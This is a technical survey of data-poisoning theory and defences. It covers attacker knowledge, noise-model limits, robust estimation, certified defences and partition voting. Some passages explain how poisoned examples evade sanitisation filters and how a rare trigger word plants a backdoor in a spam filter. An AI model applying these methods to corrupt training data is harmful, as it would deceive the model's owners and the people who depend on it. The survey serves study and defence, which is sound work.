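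Even in this problem, hiding the data does not always help. The test that needs only 215,000 examples takes too long to run in practice. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that works with the number of examples required against a sample-adaptive attacker, and strong evidence that no fast test can work with fewer, even against a sample-oblivious one. If that is right, a defender who needs an answer in reasonable time would not need fewer examples after hiding the data. Hiding the data also doesn't help when the task is to estimate the means instead of testing whether they are zero, because both attackers force the defender to collect about d/α² examples.

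The gap can be infinite when the attacker has infinitely many options for each example, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when a sample-oblivious attacker adds examples, but that no amount of data lets it estimate when the attacker is sample-adaptive. The sample-adaptive attacker adds examples that make samples from two quite different distributions look alike. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived.

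Limits on the learner's computing time can also widen the gap between attackers. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an attacker who can rewrite a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole sample and picks which examples to rewrite. A learner with unlimited time can keep its error to the order of η against either. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any multiple, such as a hundred, there are problems with a known input distribution in which fast learners tolerate that many times as much of the first attack as of the second. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the second attacker also has more freedom to choose its targets.

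### Attacking blind

An attacker at the other extreme is one that knows neither the training sample nor the distribution it came from. Beatson, Wang and Liu (2016) prove in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* that even this attacker can do harm. It knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one, and it doesn't know the learner's algorithm. A share s of the training examples is genuine, and the rest come from a distribution the attacker picks.

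The proofs rely on the fact that a learner can't choose between two explanations that predict the same data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, and an attacker supplies half of the recorded tosses. If the true coin is the 70 per cent one and the attacker's tosses come from a 30 per cent coin, half of all the tosses are heads. The result is the same if the coins are swapped, so the learner can't work out which coin is genuine, however much data it has. An attacker who picks one of the two coins at random, without knowing the true coin, will pick the opposite one half the time and so make the two cases indistinguishable.

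Beatson and colleagues express the harm as a loss of effective sample size, which is the number of clean examples that would give the same lower bound on the learner's error. When the share of genuine examples, s, is between one half and three quarters, this kind of imitation reduces the effective sample size from n to (2s − 1)²n/(1 − s). For example, if 60 per cent of 10,000 examples are genuine, the full set is equivalent to about 1,000 clean examples.

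The attacker can also spread its examples evenly over the whole range of possible values. This works even if the learner knows exactly how the attacker produces them. If the range has size one, and a fraction s of the n examples are genuine, the effective sample size is at most s²n/(1 − s). For 10,000 examples of which 30 per cent are genuine, that is fewer than 1,300, whereas a learner that could throw out the fakes would have 3,000.

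These attackers supply a lot of the data. The formula for imitation shows a loss only if they contribute more than a quarter of it, and uniform noise on a range of size one does extra harm only if they contribute more than half. The results show that hiding everything doesn't make a system safe from such an attacker, but they provide little evidence about a blind attacker who contributes 1 per cent.

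### Knowing the test input

Before poisoning the training data, an *instance-targeted* attacker knows which test input it wants the model to get wrong. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get his own application approved and doesn't care how the bank treats anyone else.

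An attacker that knows what type of customer will apply can target the training labels that affect that customer. Suppose a bank has 10,000 training examples spread evenly over 100 types of customer, and every customer of a given type has the same correct label. The bank's model gives each type the label that most of its 100 examples carry. The attacker may change 60 labels, and flipping a majority takes 51 changes, so it can do this for only one type. If it doesn't know who will apply, it can make the bank err on 1 per cent of customers. If it knows the applicant's type, it can target that type and succeed every time.

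In this example, no single poisoned dataset fools the bank about every applicant, so the attacker needs a different one for each. A bound on a model's overall error rate therefore doesn't cover instance-targeted attacks, even if it holds for every permitted dataset. A certificate for an individual prediction does, because it guarantees that no permitted dataset changes the model's answer on that input.

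Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, asked how many training examples an attacker can alter before learning fails, where learning means that the error falls towards zero as the dataset grows. They assume that some rule in the class the learner considers labels every clean example correctly. If the number of altered examples grows more slowly than the dataset (for example, 100 out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million), every class that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable, and the learner can also certify its predictions. They prove that learning becomes impossible for a class of linear classifiers if the attacker can alter a fixed fraction of the examples.

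Hanneke and colleagues worked out how much error remains with a fixed fraction. The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, written v here, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. In the bank example v is 100, because a rule can give each type of customer either label. Under the same assumption that some rule is perfect, the best achievable error is, up to a constant factor,

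error ≈ v × η

until it reaches a ceiling. The learner that achieves this splits the data, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. Without knowledge of the test input, an attacker can force an error of order η only, so this knowledge is worth up to a factor of v.

Gao and colleagues also attacked four kinds of model on real data, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to neural networks. The more accurate models were often easier to attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that a complex model fits its training data more closely, so an attacker can more easily cause an error on a particular input.

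#### When every added example is correct

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who targets a particular test instance and can add any number of training examples, as long as each is correctly labeled. Gao and colleagues note that the paper contains both positive and negative results, so this attacker can defeat learning in some cases but not others.

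A learner can stay accurate even if an attacker adds an unlimited number of correctly labelled examples. Suppose the correct rule labels every number above some cutoff as positive, and the learner puts its own cutoff halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. The attacker's additions can shift the learner's cutoff, but only within the gap between those two original examples, so the learner still classifies every test input outside the gap correctly. With 1,000 genuine examples, the gap contains on average about 0.2 per cent of test inputs, and it shrinks as the defender collects more. The learner would lose this protection if the attacker could add even a few mislabelled examples.

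#### Certifying that an answer is correct

Hanneke and colleagues' learner certifies that altering up to a stated number of examples wouldn't change a prediction. The prediction may still be wrong. For example, a model that labels everything "legitimate" is perfectly stable, but it mislabels anything that isn't legitimate. Hanneke and colleagues contrast their guarantee with the one in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* by Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma (2022), which certifies that a prediction is correct.

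Certifying that a prediction is correct requires an assumption about the clean data as well as a limit on the attacker. Suppose that some rule in a known class labels all the clean data correctly and that the attacker altered at most b examples. The correct rule then disagrees with at most b of the examples the learner receives. If every rule in the class that disagrees with at most b examples gives a test input the same label, that label must be right, even if the attacker knew the input in advance. If those rules give the input different labels, the learner can withhold the certificate.

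### Knowing the defender's random numbers

Many learning algorithms use random numbers, for instance to set a model's initial parameters. Theorists call this randomness *private* if the attacker doesn't know the numbers when it poisons the data, and *public* if it does.

When some rule fits the clean data perfectly, keeping the random numbers private reduces the learner's error by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error of order vη with a deterministic learner, which uses no random numbers, and their lower bound applies even to learners with private randomness.

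Randomness matters more when no rule is perfect. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the task is to predict one more toss. The best achievable error is one half. A deterministic learner might predict whichever side came up more often. An attacker who knows the next toss and may alter 200 of the others can almost always make the wrong side the majority, so the learner is wrong nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can push any deterministic learner to about twice the best achievable error, and leave open whether randomness would help.

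*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomising predictions helps, because the learner can then change its prediction gradually. For example, it could always predict tails if at most 40 per cent of the training tosses are heads, always predict heads if at least 60 per cent are, and steadily raise its probability of predicting heads in between. Altering 200 tosses then shifts this probability by only 10 percentage points, and the learner is wrong about 60 per cent of the time instead of nearly always. However, it sometimes predicts the less likely side of a slightly biased coin. With the best compromise, the error beyond that of the best rule is of order √(vη), apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better.

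An attacker who sees the random numbers can work out the learner's output for any dataset, as it could with a deterministic learner. This helps the attacker if the learner makes a separate random choice for every possible dataset, because it can try alterations until one produces the error it wants. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by linking the random choices across datasets. In the coin example, the learner could draw one number u between 0 and 1 and predict heads whenever its probability of heads is above u. Suppose the next toss is tails and the attacker can raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The learner errs only if u is below 0.6, which happens 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows u can tell whether it will succeed, but it can't succeed more often.

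Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner can be rebuilt in this way so that it does at least as well with public randomness as the original did with private randomness. The learner still has to draw its random numbers after the distribution is fixed, because otherwise the attacker could choose the distribution based on those numbers.

### Watching the model train

The attackers discussed so far poison a dataset once, before training begins. A *dynamic* attacker watches a system that keeps learning from its users and chooses each poisoned example based on the model's current state. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) reports that most existing certificates cover only attackers who act before training, although earlier work showed that dynamic ones can do significantly more damage. Bose and Lessard study models that learn from human feedback, some of which may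 come from hostile people. They compute bounds on the damage a dynamic attacker can do and use them to design learning algorithms that are harder to poison.

An attacker doesn't always gain by watching training. If the honest examples and their order are fixed and training is deterministic, a dynamic attacker still ends up producing one of the permitted datasets, so a certificate that holds for all of them also covers this attacker. This reasoning fails when the honest examples depend on the model, as they do when people rate a chatbot's answers. An early poisoned rating changes the later answers, and so changes what honest people rate, which leaves no fixed clean dataset against which to count the attacker's alterations.

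A bound is still possible if each poisoned example has a limited effect that fades. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at zero, and each new example moves it a tenth of the way towards that example. Honest examples always lie between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the model does. The attacker's examples can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but it controls at most one in any ten consecutive examples. A poisoned example can push the model at most 0.09 higher than the highest honest example could, and each later step removes a tenth of that excess. The total excess therefore never exceeds about 0.14, and the model stays below 0.24 regardless of what the attacker saw.

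### When more data makes up for what the attacker knows

A defender whose training sample leaks can usually recover the same guarantee by collecting more data and training on a secret subsample of it, as long as the attacker has finitely many options for each example. This may require far more data than the defender can collect, but the achievable error doesn't change.

More data doesn't make up for an attacker who knows the test input and controls a fixed fraction of the examples, because the number of examples it can alter grows with the dataset. If v is 100 and η is 0.1 per cent, an error of the order of 10 per cent remains whether the defender has ten thousand examples or ten billion. To lower the error, the defender has to reduce the fraction the attacker can alter or settle for a simpler class of rules.

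## What can be learned when part of the training data is corrupted?

If an attacker controls 5 per cent of a training set, the defender usually can't learn a perfect model, however much data it collects. How close the defender can get depends on what the attacker can do with that 5 per cent, such as whether it can choose which genuine examples to corrupt. Learning theorists have defined several such attackers, and they call these definitions noise models even when the corruption is deliberate.

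### Five kinds of corruption

In the table below, n is the number of training examples and η is the fraction that is corrupted. The corruption models are listed from mildest to harshest.

| Model | What happens to the data | What the attacker has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance flips each label with probability η | There is no attacker |
| Huber contamination | Each example comes, with probability η, from a distribution that the attacker chose in advance | None of the sample |
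| Malicious noise | Chance selects each example with probability η, and the attacker replaces the selected ones with anything | The examples so far and the learner's current state |
| Nasty noise | The attacker selects about ηn examples and replaces them with anything; chance sets the exact number | The whole sample |
| Replacement of a fixed fraction | The attacker selects up to ηn examples and replaces them with anything | The whole sample |

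Angluin and Laird introduced random label noise, which affects each example independently. Huber contamination is named after the statistician Peter Huber. Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after he set out the standard theory of learning from examples.

The attacker in each row can imitate the one in the row above. Random label noise is Huber contamination in which the attacker's distribution consists of genuine inputs with the wrong labels. A malicious attacker can draw its replacements from any distribution a Huber attacker might choose, and a nasty attacker can imitate a malicious one by choosing which examples to replace at random. The last row describes the sample-adaptive attacker of the previous section, with a corruption budget of ηn. It differs little from the nasty attacker because, with 10,000 examples and η at 1 per cent, its budget is 100 examples, while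 a nasty attacker can replace about 100, give or take 10.

Random label noise is by far the mildest kind of corruption. Suppose the same input appears 1,000 times and noise randomly flips 40 per cent of the labels. About 600 labels are still right, so a majority vote recovers the correct one. More data can overcome any noise rate below one half. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that at exactly one half, every label is a fair coin toss and gives no information about the correct rule. An attacker can do damage by corrupting far less than half of the data, because it can aim all of its corrupted examples at the same few inputs.

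A nasty attacker can also remove chosen examples, which a malicious attacker can't. Suppose one training example reveals a digit of a secret that the learner needs. A malicious attacker can add a copy with the opposite label, but the original usually survives, so the learner can detect the contradiction and treat that digit as unreliable. A nasty attacker can overwrite the original and leave no sign of the change. Blanc and colleagues use this difference to build the problems mentioned earlier, in which fast learners tolerate far more malicious noise than nasty noise.

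They also show that the difference between malicious and nasty noise is small in two cases. If a fast learner ignores every pair of examples that contradict each other, they can convert it into one that withstands nasty noise at almost half the rate of malicious noise that the original could handle. If a learner must work for every distribution of inputs, deleting examples gains the attacker little, because the remaining examples look like a sample from another distribution that the learner must also handle. In this second case, they can convert a learner with an error of 3 per cent under 1 per cent malicious noise into one with an error of about 4 per cent under 1 per cent nasty noise.

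### The limit on accuracy

Suppose two candidate rules for detecting spam agree on everything except one mass mailing, which makes up 5 per cent of all mail. One rule labels it spam and the other labels it legitimate. The defender collects 10,000 genuine emails, of which 500 are copies of the mailing, all correctly labelled. The attacker adds another 500 copies with the opposite label.

The defender now has 500 copies with each label. The data would be the same if the other rule were correct and the attacker had added the opposite labels, so the defender cannot tell from the data which rule is right. A defender who picks the wrong one misclassifies 5 per cent of all mail. The attacker supplied 500 of the 10,500 examples, or about 4.8 per cent.

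In general, let the two rules differ on a share ε of genuine inputs. Genuine examples make up 1 − η of the data, so the disputed ones make up (1 − η)ε. The attacker can match them when η = (1 − η)ε, which gives

η = ε/(1 + ε)

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the malicious noise rate is below ε/(1+ε). The proof requires only that the class contain two rules whose answers, on some four inputs, show all four combinations of yes and no. At a noise rate of ε/(1+ε), an attacker can make the distribution of examples the same whichever rule is correct, so more data and computing power don't help. The same is true at higher rates, because the attacker can make the extra examples honest.

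When the noise rate is below the limit of ε/(1 + ε), more data helps the defender, but the amount needed grows quickly as the noise rate approaches the limit. Let Δ be the gap between the noise rate and the limit, and v the VC dimension of the class. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + v/Δ examples. Ignoring the constant, if ε is 5 per cent and v is 100, this is about 10,500 examples when the gap is one percentage point, 150,000 when it is a tenth of a point and 6 million when it is a hundredth of a point.

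#### Learning from one kind of example

The limit is much stricter for a learner that sees only positive examples. Suppose a program learns to recognise normal network traffic from normal examples alone. There are 101 rare kinds of traffic, and each candidate rule treats a different one as abnormal. Only one kind really is abnormal, and the other 100 each make up 0.05 per cent of normal traffic, or 5 per cent in total. An attacker only has to add the abnormal kind at the same rate to make all 101 look equally normal. Kearns and Li prove that for t such kinds the tolerable noise rate is below ε/(t − 1), which is 0.05 per cent here instead of 4.8 per cent. Examples of abnormal traffic would have shown which rule was right, unless the attacker corrupted many of those too.

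#### Overwriting and guessing

An attacker who can choose which examples to overwrite does about twice as much damage. Suppose the mailing makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 emails. The attacker flips the labels on 500 of them, again leaving equal numbers of each label. This corrupts 5 per cent of the data, but a defender who picks the wrong rule misclassifies 10 per cent of all mail.

These figures assume that the defender gives the disputed input one fixed label. If it instead tosses a coin to label each copy of the mailing, it gets half of the copies wrong whichever rule is correct. This reduces its error in the first example from 5 per cent to 2.5. In 1999, researchers who had reduced the error by only one seventh asked whether a learner could halve it in general from a reasonable amount of data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that it can, and calculates how much random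 predictions help against other attackers. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee when η is 5 per cent, up to an amount that shrinks with more data.

| Attacker | With fixed predictions | With random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Nasty | 10 per cent | 7.5 per cent, or 5 if the learner knows the distribution of inputs |
| Selects examples but can change only their labels | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |

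Against fixed predictions, an attacker who can change only labels can do as much harm as one who can replace whole examples, so checking that the inputs are genuine doesn't reduce the worst-case harm.

The "fixed" column also depends on the disputed mail being one input that recurs constantly. Blanc points out that when no single input is common, a fixed rule can do about as well as a random one. For example, if the disputed emails were all different, the defender could choose an arbitrary half of them to call spam. The worst case for fixed predictions is somewhat artificial, since a defender could often hand-check the label of an input that makes up 5 per cent of its mail.

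### Estimating an average in many dimensions

Many defences remove examples that lie far from the average, so the defender needs an average that the attacker can't move much. The median works well for a single column of numbers. When each example consists of many measurements, the defender can take the median of each measurement separately, but the error grows with the number of measurements.

Suppose each example has 10,000 measurements, each with a true mean and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The attacker supplies 1 per cent of the examples and sets every measurement in them one unit above the true mean. This raises each median by about 0.013, because slightly fewer than half of the genuine values now lie above it. The same shift occurs in all 10,000 measurements. The distance between the estimate and the true mean is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts,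 which is 0.013 × √10,000, or about 1.3. With a million measurements it would be about 13.

Removing distant examples doesn't help, because noise puts a genuine example about √10,000 = 100 from the true mean, and the attacker's examples are also 100 away. Each measurement in the attacker's examples also looks ordinary, since it is only one standard deviation above the mean.

They stand out because they all deviate in the same direction. Genuine examples deviate in random directions, so along any one direction they spread out with a variance of about 1. Along the direction in which every measurement increases together, the attacker's examples lie 100 units from the mean and raise the variance to about 100. Diakonikolas and colleagues published a method in 2016 that exploits this. It works as follows:

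1. Find the direction in which the data have the largest variance.
2. If the variance is clearly larger than genuine data would produce, remove examples that lie far out in that direction, and start again.
3. Otherwise, average the remaining examples.

An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the data and puts it s units out along some direction moves the average by 0.01s and adds about 0.01s² to the variance. To move the average by 1.3, the attacker would have to add about 170 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.02 adds only 0.04, which the filter may miss. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of measurements, so having more of them no longer helps the attacker.

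No method can remove the error entirely. Two normal distributions whose means are 0.025 standard deviations apart overlap in all but about 1 per cent of their area. An attacker who supplies 1 per cent of the data can fill in the part that each one lacks, making the two cases look identical. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least half the distance between the means, about 0.013 standard deviations, in one of the two cases. Kearns and Li used the same argument with two rules instead of two means. The filter's error is of order η√ln(1/η), or about 0.02 in this example ignoring constant factors, which is not far above the minimum. The defender still needs about 25 million examples to estimate the mean this closely, by the formula d/α² from the previous section.

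To use the filter, the defender also needs to know how clean data vary. In the example, the defender knew that the variance in every direction should be 1. Real photographs and emails vary far more in some directions than in others, and a defender who has never seen a clean sample doesn't know how much variance to expect in each.

### Filtering before training

Results on robust estimation rely on assumptions of this kind, and often describe what happens as datasets grow without giving a figure for a particular dataset. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) sought such figures for a common kind of defence, in which the defender defines a *feasible set* of acceptable examples, discards everything outside it, and trains on the rest. The attacker sees n clean examples, knows the defender's method, and adds ηn examples of its own.

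The filters they studied remove an example if it is too far from the average of its class. A "sphere" filter measures this distance in all directions, while a "slab" filter measures it only along the line between the two class averages. The defender applies both filters and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining examples. The classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and uses the sign of that sum to choose the class.

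#### The minimax bound

Training minimises the model's total loss, a penalty that is large when the model is wrong about an example and never negative. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the loss on new data in four steps:

1. Loss on new data is about the same as average loss on the clean training data. This is an assumption, reasonable when the dataset is large and the model doesn't overfit.
2. Adding the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter can only increase the total.
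3. The filter removes no clean examples that matter much to the model. This is the second assumption.
4. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so no other model has a lower total on the same data.

The last step means that the defender can calculate a bound from any model θ, including one it would never train:

worst loss ≤ (average loss of θ on clean data) + η × (largest loss of θ on any example in the feasible set)

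The second term covers every possible attack, since no poisoned example can have a higher loss under θ than the worst one in the feasible set. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any feasible example. If the attacker adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, the worst loss is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. With the loss function in this work, the share of errors never exceeds the average loss, so the model misclassifies at most about 8 per cent of new inputs.

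To find a good θ, an algorithm alternates between finding the feasible example on which the current model has the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce that loss. The examples it finds also make up an actual attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the defender knows that the bound is close to the most damage an attacker can do.

The result is weaker than a certificate as defined earlier, because it depends on the two assumptions. It also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack wouldn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess defences at the design stage.

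#### Images and film reviews

The researchers first gave the defender the true class averages, which no real defender would know. Two image datasets were then hard to poison, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other, Dogfish, of photographs of dogs and fish. Even when the attacker added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4 per cent on either dataset. The upper bounds on the error were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for Dogfish.

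The same filters failed on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Each review has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word in the collection, compared with 784 for a picture of a digit. Most of these words are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film, so they enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. An attacker can therefore put extreme examples well inside the filters' limits.

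Steinhardt and colleagues then had the defender calculate the averages from the poisoned data, as a real defender must. The bounds for the image data were still low when the attacker added at most 5 per cent. When it added 30 per cent, the error rose from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on Dogfish. The attacker put nearly all of its examples in one place, which moved the average of one class and so rotated the line along which the slab filter measures distance. Examples far outside the original feasible set could then pass.

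### Attacks that stay inside the filter's limits

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, extended these attacks to five kinds of filter and let the attacker add only 3 per cent poisoned data. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they tested three that remove, respectively, examples a preliminary model fits badly, examples that don't follow the main patterns in the data, and examples far from their fifth nearest neighbour. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, which is more than the attacker had added. The error still rose from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on the film reviews. The filters had defeated all the earlier attacks tested, none of which was designed to evade them.

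The attacks get past the five filters in two ways. The first is to place the attacker's examples close together, which works against filters that a few examples can strongly influence. Six nearly identical examples each have five close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them all. A preliminary model is also more likely to fit a cluster than an isolated example, so a filter that removes badly fitted examples is more likely to keep the cluster. Grouping barely limits what the attacker can do. Koh and colleagues prove that for common two-class linear models and a fixed feasible set of a simple shape, the attacker can achieve any attainable result with copies of only two distinct examples, one in each class. It can vary the copies slightly at random to defeat a filter that removes duplicates.

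Poisoning 3 per cent of the data barely changes the sphere and slab filters, because the class averages hardly move. Here the attacker looks for the most damaging examples that the filters allow. Searching for these directly is slow, because the attacker has to work out what model the defender would train on each possible poisoned dataset. Koh and colleagues' faster methods first choose a target model that does badly on new data but fits the clean data almost as well as the best model does. They then look for permitted examples that would lead the defender to train a model close to the target. One of these attacks took 27 seconds on the Enron data, while the direct search took almost five hours to reach an error of 17 per cent.

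Attackers who knew less did somewhat worse. The attacks above assume that the attacker knows the test emails. When Koh and colleagues gave the attacker only the training data, the error fell from 23.7 to 19.0 per cent for their most robust attack and from 18.3 to 10.9 per cent for the direct search. Attackers who didn't know the defender's loss function or training algorithm also had trouble with the filter that removes badly fitted examples. Even so, the weakest attack made without the test emails more than tripled the original error.

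A feasible set is an extra action limit that restricts what the attacker's examples can contain, in addition to the limit on how many there are. If the defender fixes the set in advance, for example by accepting only documents that use words from an approved list, the attacker has to work within it. If the defender calculates the set from data the attacker has already corrupted, the attacker can influence the limit, and a bound calculated for the original set no longer applies. Even a limit the attacker can't change may be too loose, as the film reviews show.

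A defender can use poisoned data to build a filter, as in the method for estimating averages. The filter doesn't depend on its first measurements being right, because it keeps removing examples until the variance is low in every direction. Low variance limits how far the remaining poisoned examples can have moved the average, however the attacker chose them. A filter that checks each example only once against a poisoned average has no such guarantee.

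### Spare capacity and backdoors

All of these results concern average error on ordinary inputs. An attacker who plants a backdoor would rather leave that error unchanged, to avoid suspicion.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, attribute backdoors to a model's ability to learn things that don't affect how it treats ordinary inputs. For example, a spam filter might give each word a weight and add up the weights. The word "zqxv" never occurs in ordinary mail, so its weight doesn't affect how the filter treats that mail. An attacker adds spam that contains "zqxv" to the training data and labels it legitimate. Training can fit both these examples and the clean ones by weighting "zqxv" so strongly towards "legitimate" that it outweighs everything else. The attacker can then get spam through by including the word, while the filter handles all other mail as before.

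The *memorisation capacity* of a class of rules is the largest number of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some rule in the class gives all the inputs in each set their assigned label and still agrees with the correct rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The capacity can be zero and never exceeds the VC dimension. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features whose ordinary inputs vary in only 9,000 independent directions, the capacity is at least 1,000 if the attacker may add anything to an input.

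Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor exactly when this capacity is at least one, counting only the sets of inputs that a permitted trigger can produce. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. They assume that some rule in the class is correct on all clean data and that the learner picks a rule with the fewest errors on its training set. Their attacker adds inputs with a trigger and a false label, so the result doesn't cover clean-label poisoning.

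The capacity can be zero even for linear classifiers. If ordinary inputs fill a region of the space, with no gaps or unused directions, any change to the boundary that misclassifies a triggered input in that region also misclassifies some ordinary ones. Richer classes can have capacity above zero even when ordinary inputs fill the space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer switches once, from no to yes. If the learner can use rules that switch up to five times, the four extra switches let it mislabel two individual numbers. An ordinary input has zero probability of being exactly either number, so the error on ordinary inputs remains zero.

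The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and on how reliably the backdoor should work, but not on the number of clean examples. If 1,000 are enough, they make up about 1 per cent of a dataset of 100,000 and 0.001 per cent of one of 100 million. Collecting more clean data therefore reduces the poisoned fraction but doesn't remove the backdoor, at least in this model.

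Hiding the data from the attacker may not help either. If a linear classifier has far more features than the ordinary inputs use and leaves a clear margin between the classes, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary inputs look like.

A defender who knows which triggers are possible can do better by looking for a rule that gives every training example its stated label both with and without each possible trigger. If the data contain enough poisoned examples, no such rule exists, because genuine spam must still be classified as spam when the trigger is added, while the poisoned spam carries the trigger and is labeled as not spam. The training error then stays high, so the defender can tell that something is wrong. Manoj and Blum tried this on handwritten digits, and the error rose with the share of poisoned examples. They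 also prove that learning a model without backdoors is about as hard as finding and deleting enough of the poisoned examples, under similar assumptions and when at most a third of the data is poisoned.

Without such knowledge, the defender can learn almost nothing about backdoors from a low average error. If the trigger appears in one ordinary email in a million, misclassifying every email that contains it adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error, and a test on 10,000 emails will almost certainly miss it. But the attacker can put the trigger in every email it sends. The Kearns and Li limit and the bounds for filtered data concern average error, so the defender needs a guarantee for the individual input, as with instance-targeted poisoning.

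## How can a prediction be certified against a stated number of poisoned examples?

A certificate against poisoning usually covers one input at a time, for a stated corruption budget. A defender could produce one by retraining the model on every permitted dataset, but there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100. Four methods are more practical: splitting the data among models that vote, training on random samples with added noise, limiting the influence of each example through differential privacy, and calculating how much an attacker could change the result of an ordinary training run.

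### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the simplest of these methods. It works as follows:

1. Assign every training example to one of k partitions, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each partition. Training must be deterministic, so the defender sorts the examples and fixes the random seeds.
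3. Show the test input to all k models and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes. In a tie, return whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

Because the rule in the first step assigns each example to a partition using only that example's contents, adding or removing an example changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If the defender instead assigned examples to partitions in turn, one added example would shift all the later ones into different partitions and could affect every model.

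Suppose 1,000 partitions vote 700 to 300 that an email is spam. In the worst case, each example the attacker adds reaches a different partition and turns a "spam" vote into a "legitimate" one. This closes the gap of 400 by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After 199 additions the vote is 501 to 499, and the answer is still "spam". One more makes it 500 each. The vote therefore tolerates 199 additions, or 200 if the tie rule favours "spam". In general, if the leading class has a votes and its closest rival has b, the number tolerated is

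(a − b − 1)/2, or (a − b)/2 if the tie rule favours the leader,

rounded down to a whole number.

Adding or removing a training example counts as one change. Replacing an example counts as two, because the removal and the addition can affect different partitions, so the same vote tolerates 99 replacements, or 100 with a favourable tie rule. Changing a label also counts as two, unless the partition rule ignores labels, in which case the example stays in its partition and affects only one model.

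The defender doesn't have to keep the partition rule secret, because the count already allows for an attacker that can reach any partitions it chooses and control a model with one bad example.

The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data, which the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues requires. If the defender's data differ from the clean data by at most 199 additions and removals, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. This is also true for an input that contains a backdoor trigger. The certificate then shows that the poisoned examples didn't determine the answer, but models trained on clean data might misclassify the altered input too.

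### What splitting costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test images are both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
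|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

A vote among k models can never tolerate more than k/2 changes, so a large certificate needs many partitions. This works well on MNIST, because 20 digits are enough to train a weak model and the models' errors largely cancel out. On CIFAR-10, smaller partitions make the models so much worse that the certificate shrinks. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack. Networks trained on the whole of CIFAR-10 commonly exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Even with the best certificate in the table, accuracy is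 about 20 percentage points lower, and the protection covers nine poisoned images out of 50,000.

Limiting the attacker to changing labels, not images, makes certification much easier. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need splitting. In this setting, with 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote was 89 per cent accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. An earlier method, which simulates random label flips during training, tolerated 175.

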